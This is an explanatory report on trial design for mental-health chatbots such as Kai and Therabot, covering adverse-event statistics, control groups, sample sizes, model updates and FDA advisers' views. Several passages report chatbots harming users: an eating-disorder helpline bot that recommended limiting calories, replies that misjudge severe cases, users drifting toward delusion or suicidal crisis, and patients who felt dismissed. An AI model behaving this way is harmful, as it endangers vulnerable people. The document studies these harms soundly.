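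The makers of Woebot tested a generative version of their chatbot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. After the trial, reviewers read all the generated text and found no failures of the technical guardrails. They classed every case as a true negative, meaning that there was nothing to block. This suggests that what users read was safe, but it does not show whether the guardrails would have stopped a dangerous reply.

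Studies of digital treatments often record harm poorly. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 23 registered trials. According to the summary in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, 69% of the trials had published some statement about identifying adverse events, but only 26% reported how many there were, and 17% reported whether the events were related to the treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, a review of chatbots for habits such as exercise and smoking, only one of 15 studies reported on adverse events.

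The number of harms found also depends on how researchers ask. In the Stockholm trial, Hlynsson and colleagues gave participants a checklist of 20 negative effects, and people reported about four each. A trial that waits for participants to complain will look safer than one that uses a checklist, even if the treatments are equally safe.

### How often people get worse in human therapy

Some patients also get worse with human therapists. In *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018), Cuijpers and others found that only 6% of trials comparing therapy with a control group reported how many patients deteriorated. In those trials, a median of 4% of patients deteriorated in the therapy groups and 11% in the control groups.

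Many of that 4% might have got worse anyway, so therapists did not necessarily harm them. Overall, therapy prevented more deterioration than it caused, but it could still have harmed some patients who would otherwise have been fine. The 6% of trials that reported deterioration may also have been unusually careful or had good results to report.

Some distress is also part of effective treatment. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial of a therapist-guided online course for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Mild adverse events, mainly anxiety and low well-being, affected 32% of people on the course and 13% of those in supportive therapy. These events had passed within three months for all but four people on the course. Two of those four slept badly because of anxiety, which they attributed to exposure exercises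 that are meant to be uncomfortable.

The useful way to measure harm from chatbots is to compare the share of people in each randomised group who got clearly worse. If 4% get worse in one group and 11% in the other, a trial needs about 220 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Kai trial had more than 320 people per group, so its researchers could make this comparison with the scores they already have.

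### Kai users' wish to seek therapy

Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. According to Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a blog post from a company that makes a journalling app, about three in ten students in each group in the April paper wanted to see a therapist at the start. After 12 weeks, the share had fallen among Kai users, risen among those on the waiting list and stayed about the same in group therapy.

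Students were randomly assigned to use Kai or wait, so the chatbot probably did reduce their wish for therapy compared with waiting. That could be good or bad, depending on which students changed their minds. Hurroz reports that Shoshani and colleagues suggest students may have needed less help, or may have become comfortable enough with the chatbot to stop looking for help they still needed.

The researchers could partly separate these explanations by comparing the 52 Kai users whose anxiety dropped below the clinical threshold with the 40 whose anxiety stayed at or above it. A loss of interest in therapy would be unsurprising in the first group but concerning in the second. Intentions are also a weak guide to behaviour, and nobody has shown that Kai users delayed treatment. Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* notes that the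 trial did not fully assess effects on the use of health care.

### The rule of three

A trial with no serious adverse events does not show that their true rate is zero. If each user has a probability p of a serious event, the chance that none of n users has one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

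p ≈ 3 / n

If no serious events occur among n users, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For Kai's 336 users, the limit is 3/336, or about 0.9%. The true rate of serious events over 12 weeks could be zero, or as high as about one in 112.

If 0.9% of a million similar users had a serious event, that would be about 9,000 people. The real number may be much lower, but the trial does not rule out a number that high. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a trial with 336 users would still have a 71% chance of recording no serious events, even though about 1,000 people in a million would have one.

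This calculation also assumes that the researchers would have heard about every serious event. Three months after treatment, only 213 Kai users answered the questionnaires. If the researchers could learn of later events only from those users, the limit for that period rises to 3/213, or 1.4%.

To rule out a rate of serious events above one in 10,000, researchers would need to observe 30,000 users with no such events. A group that large would have some, because people with depression or anxiety sometimes end up in hospital whatever app they use. Researchers would then have to determine whether the chatbot had increased the number. If 0.2% of people had a serious event without the chatbot and 0.4% with it, a trial would need nearly 12,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

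### Excluded patients and supervised chats

The 0.9% limit applies only to people like the trial's participants who use the chatbot under similar supervision. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with current psychosis, acute suicidality or severe conditions needing immediate care. The Stockholm researchers also excluded people with elevated suicidality. Such exclusions are reasonable when nobody knows whether a treatment is safe, but they leave out the people most likely to be seriously harmed.

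Severely ill people use chatbots even when trials exclude them. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey in which almost half of severely distressed adults who used generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health. Suppose that severely ill people make up a tenth of a product's users, and that one in 50 of them has a serious event, compared with one in 1,000 other users. The overall rate would be 0.29%, almost three times the 0.1% expected in a trial that excluded severely ill people.

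Supervision also makes a trial safer than ordinary use. When Therabot gave medical advice, someone noticed and corrected it. If a million people used it as heavily as the trial's participants did, they would send about 260 million messages in four weeks, far too many for staff to read every reply. A company would have to rely on software to choose which conversations a human sees, so the chatbot's safety would depend on how many dangerous conversations the software missed. Digital Health Insights reports that Therabot's researchers caution that such tools are far from ready for unsupervised use. Shoshani told Dolan that clinical professionals need to monitor the AI constantly.

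Chatbots have already caused problems outside trials. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* reports that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had to withdraw a helpline chatbot that had recommended limiting calories. Checking individual replies would catch advice like that, but some harms build up gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people, even when no single message is overtly unsafe.

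### What the research on everyday use shows

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) covers 119 articles. It includes both general-purpose chatbots that people use without clinical oversight and chatbots meant for mental health. The largest group, 36 articles, concerned emotional dependence. Another 32 were conceptual, 29 were empirical studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 15 dealt with overreliance on chatbots for thinking, and seven dealt with "AI psychosis", the possible link between chatbots and delusions.

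The review shows that chatbots can give harmful replies, but not how often users come to harm. Of the 29 studies of mental health support, 18 tested chatbots on invented messages or benchmarks. In these tests, chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but they sometimes misjudged severe cases or gave inappropriate advice. The results may not apply to real users, who have long chat histories, write differently from researchers and may ignore bad advice. Diel and colleagues conclude that, for direct psychiatric harms, "the occurrence rate and impact on users remain similarly unclear". Six of the seven articles on AI psychosis were conceptual.

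The evidence on dependence is mostly correlational. People who depend on chatbots tend to be lonelier and more depressed, but loneliness may lead people to chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonelier. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the researchers' changes to chatbot use had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results suggest that existing problems explain at least part of the correlation. The questionnaires used to measure dependence also lack clinical validation, so one survey's finding that 76% of users were lightly to moderately dependent does not mean that this many have a disorder.

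In the Kai trial, the loneliest students wrote about 2,490 words a week to the chatbot, twice as many as the least lonely. Students who sent more messages also improved more, so heavy use was not obviously harmful. But Shoshani and colleagues report loneliness only at the start, so their results cannot show whether Kai left these students more or less connected to other people.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out articles about benefits and did not assess the quality of the studies they included, so their review does not show that chatbots do more harm than good. They also cite an estimate by OpenAI that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. That figure comes from the company's own classifiers and does not mean that ChatGPT caused the distress. A typical trial can reveal little about problems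 this rare, because at that rate a group of 336 users would include, on average, about 0.5 people with such signs.

Case reports can identify a harm long before a trial would, but they don't give its rate. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three reported that their suicidal thoughts worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many similar patients had used chatbots, and how many of those would have become more suicidal anyway.

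## Trial designs that could show benefit or equivalence

A chatbot could be much better than no treatment and still much worse than a therapist, so researchers have to choose a control group that fits the claim they want to test.

| Question | Groups to compare | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot help at all? | Chatbot; usual care | Record what usual care consisted of |
| Does the conversation add anything to the course material? | Chatbot; the same exercises in a workbook or scripted program | Give both groups the same content |
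| Is it as good as a therapist? | Chatbot; therapist; usual care | Check that the therapists beat usual care |
| Does it help people waiting for a therapist? | Chatbot while waiting; ordinary waiting | Measure symptoms before therapy starts |

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list probably exaggerates its benefit for people who could get other care. For people waiting for a therapist, a waiting list is the right control, because they would otherwise just be waiting. Researchers must then measure the main outcome before most patients' first appointment. The London trial of Wysa measured it so late that patients had already had nearly six sessions on average. Researchers should also record how many patients still take up therapy when their turn comes, since Kai users became less inclined to seek it.

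Researchers can find out what the conversation adds by giving the control group the same exercises in a workbook, as McFadyen and colleagues did. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a trial by the makers of Woebot, isolated the language model more precisely. It gave 81 people a version of Woebot with generative elements and 79 people a rule-based version. The trial was double-blind, so participants did not know which version they had, and their hopes of improving should have been about equal in the two groups. But it lasted only two weeks, and a trial that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. A longer and larger trial with the same design would be a good test of whether language models improve on scripts.

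### A full comparison with therapists

To test whether a chatbot treats depression as well as a therapist does, researchers could recruit adults whom a clinician has diagnosed with depression in a structured interview. They would randomly assign each person to 12 weekly sessions of individual CBT with a qualified therapist, to a CBT chatbot, or to usual care from their family doctor.

Whether participants have a diagnosis matters because many chatbot trials recruit people with mild symptoms, who have little room to improve under any treatment. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* adds that chatbot studies often exclude people with severe, complicated or high-risk conditions. It argues that a chatbot must either work for a broader range of patients or be presented as a tool for limited problems, such as mild depression. A trial that enrolled only people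 with moderate depression could support a claim about moderate depression, but not about therapy in general.

The usual-care group gives the trial assay sensitivity, because comparing it with the therapist group shows whether the therapists' treatment worked. Usual care is also easier to defend than a waiting list when follow-up lasts a year, because nobody has to go without help.

Researchers could match the amount of contact, for example by limiting the chatbot to one 50-minute session a week, to test whether an hour with the chatbot helps patients as much as an hour with a therapist. For a decision about services, it makes more sense to leave chatbot use unlimited, because a health service would probably let patients use the chatbot whenever they liked, and constant access may be its main advantage. Researchers could then record how many hours each group spends in treatment, so that readers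 can see whether chatbot patients spent, say, three times as many hours to do equally well.

Patients will know whether they are talking to a therapist, which may influence how they fill in questionnaires. Interviewers who don't know which treatment a patient had should therefore also rate symptoms, perhaps by phone. This removes the interviewer's bias but not the patient's. Patients may also reveal their treatment ("my therapist told me to..."), so the interviewers should record which treatment they think each patient had. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding failed.

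Researchers should measure symptoms at the end of treatment and again after six and twelve months to see whether any benefit lasts. They also have to decide whether patients keep the chatbot after week 12. If patients keep it, the later comparison is between a treatment that continues and one that has ended. That may be realistic, but it can't show that the chatbot's benefit lasts without further use. Taking the chatbot away, however, may upset some patients. Michael Heinz told Valley News (2026) that some Therabot users had formed an alliance with the bot and, he thought, were disappointed when the trial ended. His team now ends each study with a formal hand-off.

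### How many patients

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2/n) standard deviations. The trial shows non-inferiority if the estimated shortfall plus 1.96 standard errors is below the margin. Because the estimate itself varies by chance, researchers leave room for another 0.84 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of success if the two treatments are equally good. The margin must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

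n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

For a margin of 0.30, about 175 people per group must complete the final questionnaire, and for 0.20, 393 must. If only 55% complete it, as in the feedback groups of the Stockholm trial, researchers using the 0.30 margin have to recruit 175 / 0.55, or about 318 people per group. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision, but not for any bias from dropout.

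The formula also treats every patient as independent, although patients who share a therapist tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose differences between therapists account for a share ρ of the variation in outcomes, and k therapists treat equal numbers of patients. The squared standard error of the difference is then

1/n + (1 − ρ)/n + ρ/k

The 1/n term is for the chatbot group, whose members all have the same "therapist", and the other two terms are for the therapist group. The last term doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows. If ρ is 0.05 and the margin is 0.30, a trial with 20 therapists needs 218 people per group, while one with five therapists needs more than 1,300 per group.

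| Margin | PHQ-9 points (if the standard deviation is 5) | Completers per group, ignoring therapists | Recruits per group if 55% finish | Completers per group with 20 therapists | Recruits per group if 55% finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 175 | 318 | 218 | 396 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 393 | 715 | 752 | 1,367 |

The usual-care group can be smaller because therapists should outperform usual care by more than the margin. With 100 people in that group and 218 in the therapist group, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting a therapist effect of 0.43. With a margin of 0.30, 536 people must complete the trial, which means recruiting about 975 at Stockholm's completion rate. The Kai trial enrolled about that many, so the size is realistic. The main expense is therapy, with up to 4,750 sessions for the 396 patients assigned to therapists.

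Adjusting for patients' starting scores reduces the number of people a trial needs. If scores before and after treatment correlate at 0.5, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, and the simple estimate for a margin of 0.30 falls from 175 people per group to about 131. But the number needed rises quickly if the chatbot is slightly worse than the therapists. If the true shortfall is 0.10, it is only 0.20 below the 0.30 margin, so the trial needs 393 people per group instead of 175, before any adjustment.

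To show strict equivalence, researchers have to rule out that the chatbot is either better or worse than therapists by more than the margin. This requires about 234 people per group for a margin of 0.30 and 526 for 0.20, again ignoring therapist effects. Non-inferiority is usually the more sensible aim, because few patients would object to a chatbot that was better.

The same formula gives the sample size for a trial of whether the chatbot helps at all, with the margin replaced by the smallest effect worth detecting. If that effect is 0.24, the value Plessen and colleagues use, each group needs 273 people who complete the trial. Most chatbot trials so far have been much smaller.

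### Justifying the margin

Researchers should base the margin on how much the therapists' treatment is known to help, not on how many patients the trial would need. A common rule is that the new treatment must keep at least half of that benefit. In the trials pooled by Cuijpers and colleagues, therapy beat usual care by 0.63 standard deviations, half of which is about 0.32. After correction for unpublished results, the effect across all control groups was 0.43, half of which is about 0.22. A margin of 0.30 needs fewer than half as many patients as one of 0.20, but it is defensible only if the larger estimate is right, so 0.20 is safer.

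The margin should also make sense to patients. An average shortfall of 0.30, or 1.5 points on the PHQ-9, is less than the 2 points patients tend to notice, but it could still mean that fewer patients recover. In the same pooled trials, an average effect of 0.77 went with about 22 extra patients per hundred whose symptoms halved. If the two fall in proportion, losing 0.30 would mean about 9 fewer such patients per hundred, and losing 0.20 about 6 fewer. Some patients might accept this in exchange for free treatment that starts the same day, while others would not, and researchers could ask them before setting the margin.

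Researchers should set the margin in questionnaire points and publish it in a registry before enrolling anyone. If they define it as 0.30 standard deviations and calculate the standard deviation from the trial data, a more varied group of patients will increase the permitted loss.

### Models that change during the trial

A trial with a year of recruitment and a year of follow-up may outlast the model it is testing. McKinney and colleagues recommend that evaluations specify a locked version of the model instead of one that is continuously updated. Locking a version is easiest when researchers run the model on their own computers, as Dartmouth does with Therabot. A company that rents its model from another firm may have to switch models when that firm withdraws the old version.

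If the chatbot must change during the trial, the researchers should move all its users to the new version on a recorded date and keep randomising people to every group before and after that date. They can then estimate the chatbot's effect in each period, but comparing the two effects is much less precise than estimating the overall effect. If half the patients enrol in each period, a trial that can reliably detect an overall effect of 0.30 can reliably detect a difference between versions only if it is at least 0.60, so the researchers could miss a modest improvement or decline.

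The model's name alone doesn't identify the treatment, because the developer's standing instructions, the safety filters and the memory of earlier conversations also shape the replies. In *Review Reports*, published by MDPI, reviewers criticised a study comparing CBT from an AI with CBT from humans for saying too little about how the chatbot's prompts changed during sessions. Without that information, readers can't tell exactly what the patients received.

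### Control patients with their own chatbots

Participants in the control group can still use ChatGPT, even though researchers withhold the trial's chatbot from them. In a University of New Hampshire survey reported by Valley News, 4% of state residents said they used AI for therapy or companionship, but the share is probably higher among people who volunteer for a trial of a therapy chatbot.

If the trial's chatbot has a true effect of 0.40, and 30% of the control group uses a general chatbot that works equally well, the measured effect falls to 0.7 × 0.40, or 0.28. The trial then needs about 200 people per group to detect it instead of 100. The result is still a fair estimate of what the product adds when people already use ChatGPT, but it underestimates the benefit over using no chatbot.

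In a non-inferiority trial, outside help can make a chatbot seem as good as a therapist when it is worse. If patients in the chatbot group start seeing a private therapist, the two groups' treatments become more alike, and the difference in their outcomes shrinks. Researchers should ask patients in every group each month whether they are receiving other treatment or using other chatbots. They should also check whether the result holds among patients who kept to their assigned treatment, although that comparison is no longer fully randomised.

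Trials could make ChatGPT a planned comparison group, as Kuta and colleagues did, but with several hundred people per group. This is better than excluding everyone who uses ChatGPT, which would leave an unusual sample.

### Who reads the messages

People checked the AI's messages in both the trial by Heinz and colleagues and the Stockholm trial, so the results apply only to products with similar supervision.

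Under a law that Vermont passed in 2026, patients may receive mental health advice written by an AI only after a licensed professional has checked it, according to Valley News. This would hardly be practical for a chatbot that replies within seconds, but it could work for weekly written feedback like Stockholm's.

Researchers should report how many minutes staff spend per patient, since a chatbot that needs an hour of supervision a week saves little staff time. They could also randomly assign patients to a system in which staff review every conversation or one in which software selects the conversations they review. In the second group, staff would read the remaining conversations afterwards and count the dangerous messages the software missed. This would show how well the software detects dangerous messages, even if the trial is too small to compare rates of rare harms.

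### Adding a chatbot to therapy

In an add-on trial, everyone gets therapy and half also get the chatbot. Veeva's *therapy and tech study*, a registry listing, describes one with 204 people who are already in individual therapy. One group will also use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the other will continue therapy as usual. The trial is listed as double-blind, but participants will know whether they have been asked to use a chatbot. With 102 people per group and no dropout, it could reliably detect an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, which is a lot to expect from adding a chatbot to therapy that may already be working.

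A factorial trial tests two treatments at once. For example, researchers could randomly assign patients to a chatbot or a workbook, and separately to a short weekly phone call from a person or no call. Everyone in the four resulting groups contributes to both comparisons, so about 546 completers would be enough to detect an effect of 0.24 for either the chatbot or the calls. Two separate trials would need twice as many in total. Testing whether the calls make the chatbot more useful would take four times as many completers as the factorial trial, if the aim were to detect a difference of 0.24 between the chatbot's effect with calls and without them.

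In stepped care, patients start with a cheap treatment and move to a more intensive one if they don't improve. A trial of this approach would randomly assign people to start with a chatbot or a therapist. Anyone in the chatbot group whose PHQ-9 score had not fallen by 5 points after six weeks would then see a therapist. Researchers would compare the two groups' symptoms after a year and the therapist hours each group used. This may be the most useful design for a health service, because the chatbot doesn't need to match a therapist for everyone, as long as people it isn't helping are identified early enough that they don't lose months or give up on treatment.

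When a service has already decided to introduce a chatbot, it can randomize the order in which its clinics start, using those that have not started as controls. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, discussed this "stepped-wedge" design with advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. With a language model, though, more clinics use the chatbot in later months and they use newer versions of it, so researchers may struggle to separate the effect of an update from other changes over time.

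### Testing proxies inside the trials

Any trial that compares two chatbots, or a chatbot with therapists, could also help show whether ratings and similarity scores predict patient outcomes. Researchers would need to save the conversations and, with patients' permission, record the therapy sessions. Patients could rate their alliance with the chatbot or therapist in the third week, and researchers could measure symptoms at the same time so that they don't mistake early improvement for an effect of the alliance.

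Afterwards, experts who don't know the outcomes could score a random sample of sessions from each group, and an LLM judge could score all of them. McKinney and colleagues advise keeping the judge unchanged throughout a study and choosing one from a different model family than the system it scores, since models can give much higher scores to writing from their own family. They also recommend that people check a sample of the judge's scores. To calculate a similarity score, the researchers could ask two therapists to answer the same sample of patients' messages and compare the chatbot's replies with those of both therapists.

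The trial report should give the difference between the groups on each proxy next to the difference in symptoms. Researchers can pool results across trials only if other teams use the same measures. Privacy is the main obstacle. Heinz told Valley News that removing names is not enough to make therapy conversations anonymous, so consent forms should say who will read or score them and where the software will run.

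### Reporting standards

SPIRIT and CONSORT are checklists for randomised trials. SPIRIT covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial, and CONSORT covers the published report. Both have extensions for AI. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* adds 15 items to SPIRIT, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 to CONSORT.

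| Information required by both extensions | Example for a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|
| Version of the AI system | Model, standing instructions and filters, with dates |
| Intended use and users | For adults with moderate depression, without a therapist |
| How people handle its inputs and outputs | Whether staff read replies before or after patients do |
| Performance errors | How researchers look for harmful replies and missed crises, or why they don't |
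| Access | Whether other researchers can use the system or its code |

Liu and colleagues also want reports to state whether the version changed during the trial, what changed and why, and whether earlier studies used the same version. Journal editors told them that manuscripts often lack details like these.

The guidelines were written when most medical AI made diagnoses, often from images. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out systems that keep learning from new data, and noted that the checklist would need revisiting once "AI as therapy" became more common. A chatbot trial can also satisfy every item and still have a useless control group, because the checklists only govern what researchers report.

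The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated the general checklist, which now has 30 items, with a new section on open science. Another guideline, CHART, covers studies of how well chatbots summarise clinical evidence and give health advice, according to *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025). It would therefore suit a study that rates replies better than a trial that measures depression. The choice has become confusing enough that Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) wrote a guide to which checklist to use, *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*.

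### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should expect for generative AI devices for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

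According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members felt that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls for studies of this nature". They wanted participants who resemble real patients, and analyses that count false negatives, such as a crisis the chatbot misses. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that they wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including daily functioning. They also favoured testing in steps, beginning with clinicians supervising the device.

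The committee was more cautious about a version that people could buy without a prescription and use without a clinician. Members discussed whether trials should have to show that it performs as well as a device with human involvement (non-inferiority). They also wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time". They were more comfortable with such a device for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression.

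The Therabot trial used a waiting list as its control group and followed participants for eight weeks, so by this standard it would be a promising start but not enough. The Kai trial had better control groups and a longer follow-up, but neither research team was independent of the makers of the chatbot it tested.

The committee only advises the FDA, and neither document sets a margin, a sample size or a minimum length for trials. In August 2026, Valley News reported that no federal agency had settled who oversees these tools. Heinz doubts that Therabot will ever get FDA approval, because the agency is used to products that stay the same.

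### Trials under way

According to Dartmouth, the Therabot team had several trials in different clinical settings finishing or about to start in July 2026. Trials with clinic patients would be a more demanding test than trials with people who answer online advertisements. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to market, so independent teams will need to repeat any good result.

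The planned experiment with Kai and individual counselling would compare the right treatments. By the simple formula, however, a trial with about 55 students per group has an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority only if the margin is at least 0.53, which is most of the benefit of therapy over usual care. If Carlbring's team runs the larger study it has mentioned, it will have to recruit more participants and keep a much larger share of them to the end.

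### Are trials too slow?

Therabot's developers took about six years to go from starting the project to publishing trial results, and language models changed greatly in that time. A trial of the size and length described here would take at least two years, and by the end its chatbot might run on a model that is no longer sold. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency short of resources.

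Several people at the meeting proposed ways to deal with this. Under the FDA's existing framework for predetermined change control plans, a company describes future updates and how it will test them. Jacobson argued that developers should evaluate their own models continuously while the FDA audits the process. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted companies to let outside researchers run simulated crises on each version of their models. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to leaving such questions until after approval, and said regulators should examine how a model's behaviour drifts before the model reaches patients.

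Automated tests are well suited to checking safety. A developer can use them to find out in an afternoon whether a new version has started recommending medication or missing obvious suicidal statements. But nobody has validated a quick test that predicts whether the new version relieves depression as well as the old one. An update could pass every simulated crisis test and still be worse at persuading people to do their exposure exercises.

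A company with many users can test that faster than the objection suggests by randomly assigning new users to the old or the new version and comparing their PHQ-9 scores after eight weeks. With a margin of 0.20, it needs 393 completers per group, which a popular app might recruit in a few days. Arean told the committee that new therapeutic strategies should have separate trials. A chatbot that switches from CBT to psychodynamic therapy would therefore need another full trial, while one that receives a newer model might need only this shorter comparison.

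Losses can add up over a chain of such comparisons. If each version is allowed to be up to 0.20 worse than the one before, three updates could lose 0.60, almost the entire advantage of therapy over usual care, without any version failing its test. Developers can prevent this by comparing each new version with the one tested in the original trial. Once they can no longer run that version, they need a new trial with a usual-care group.
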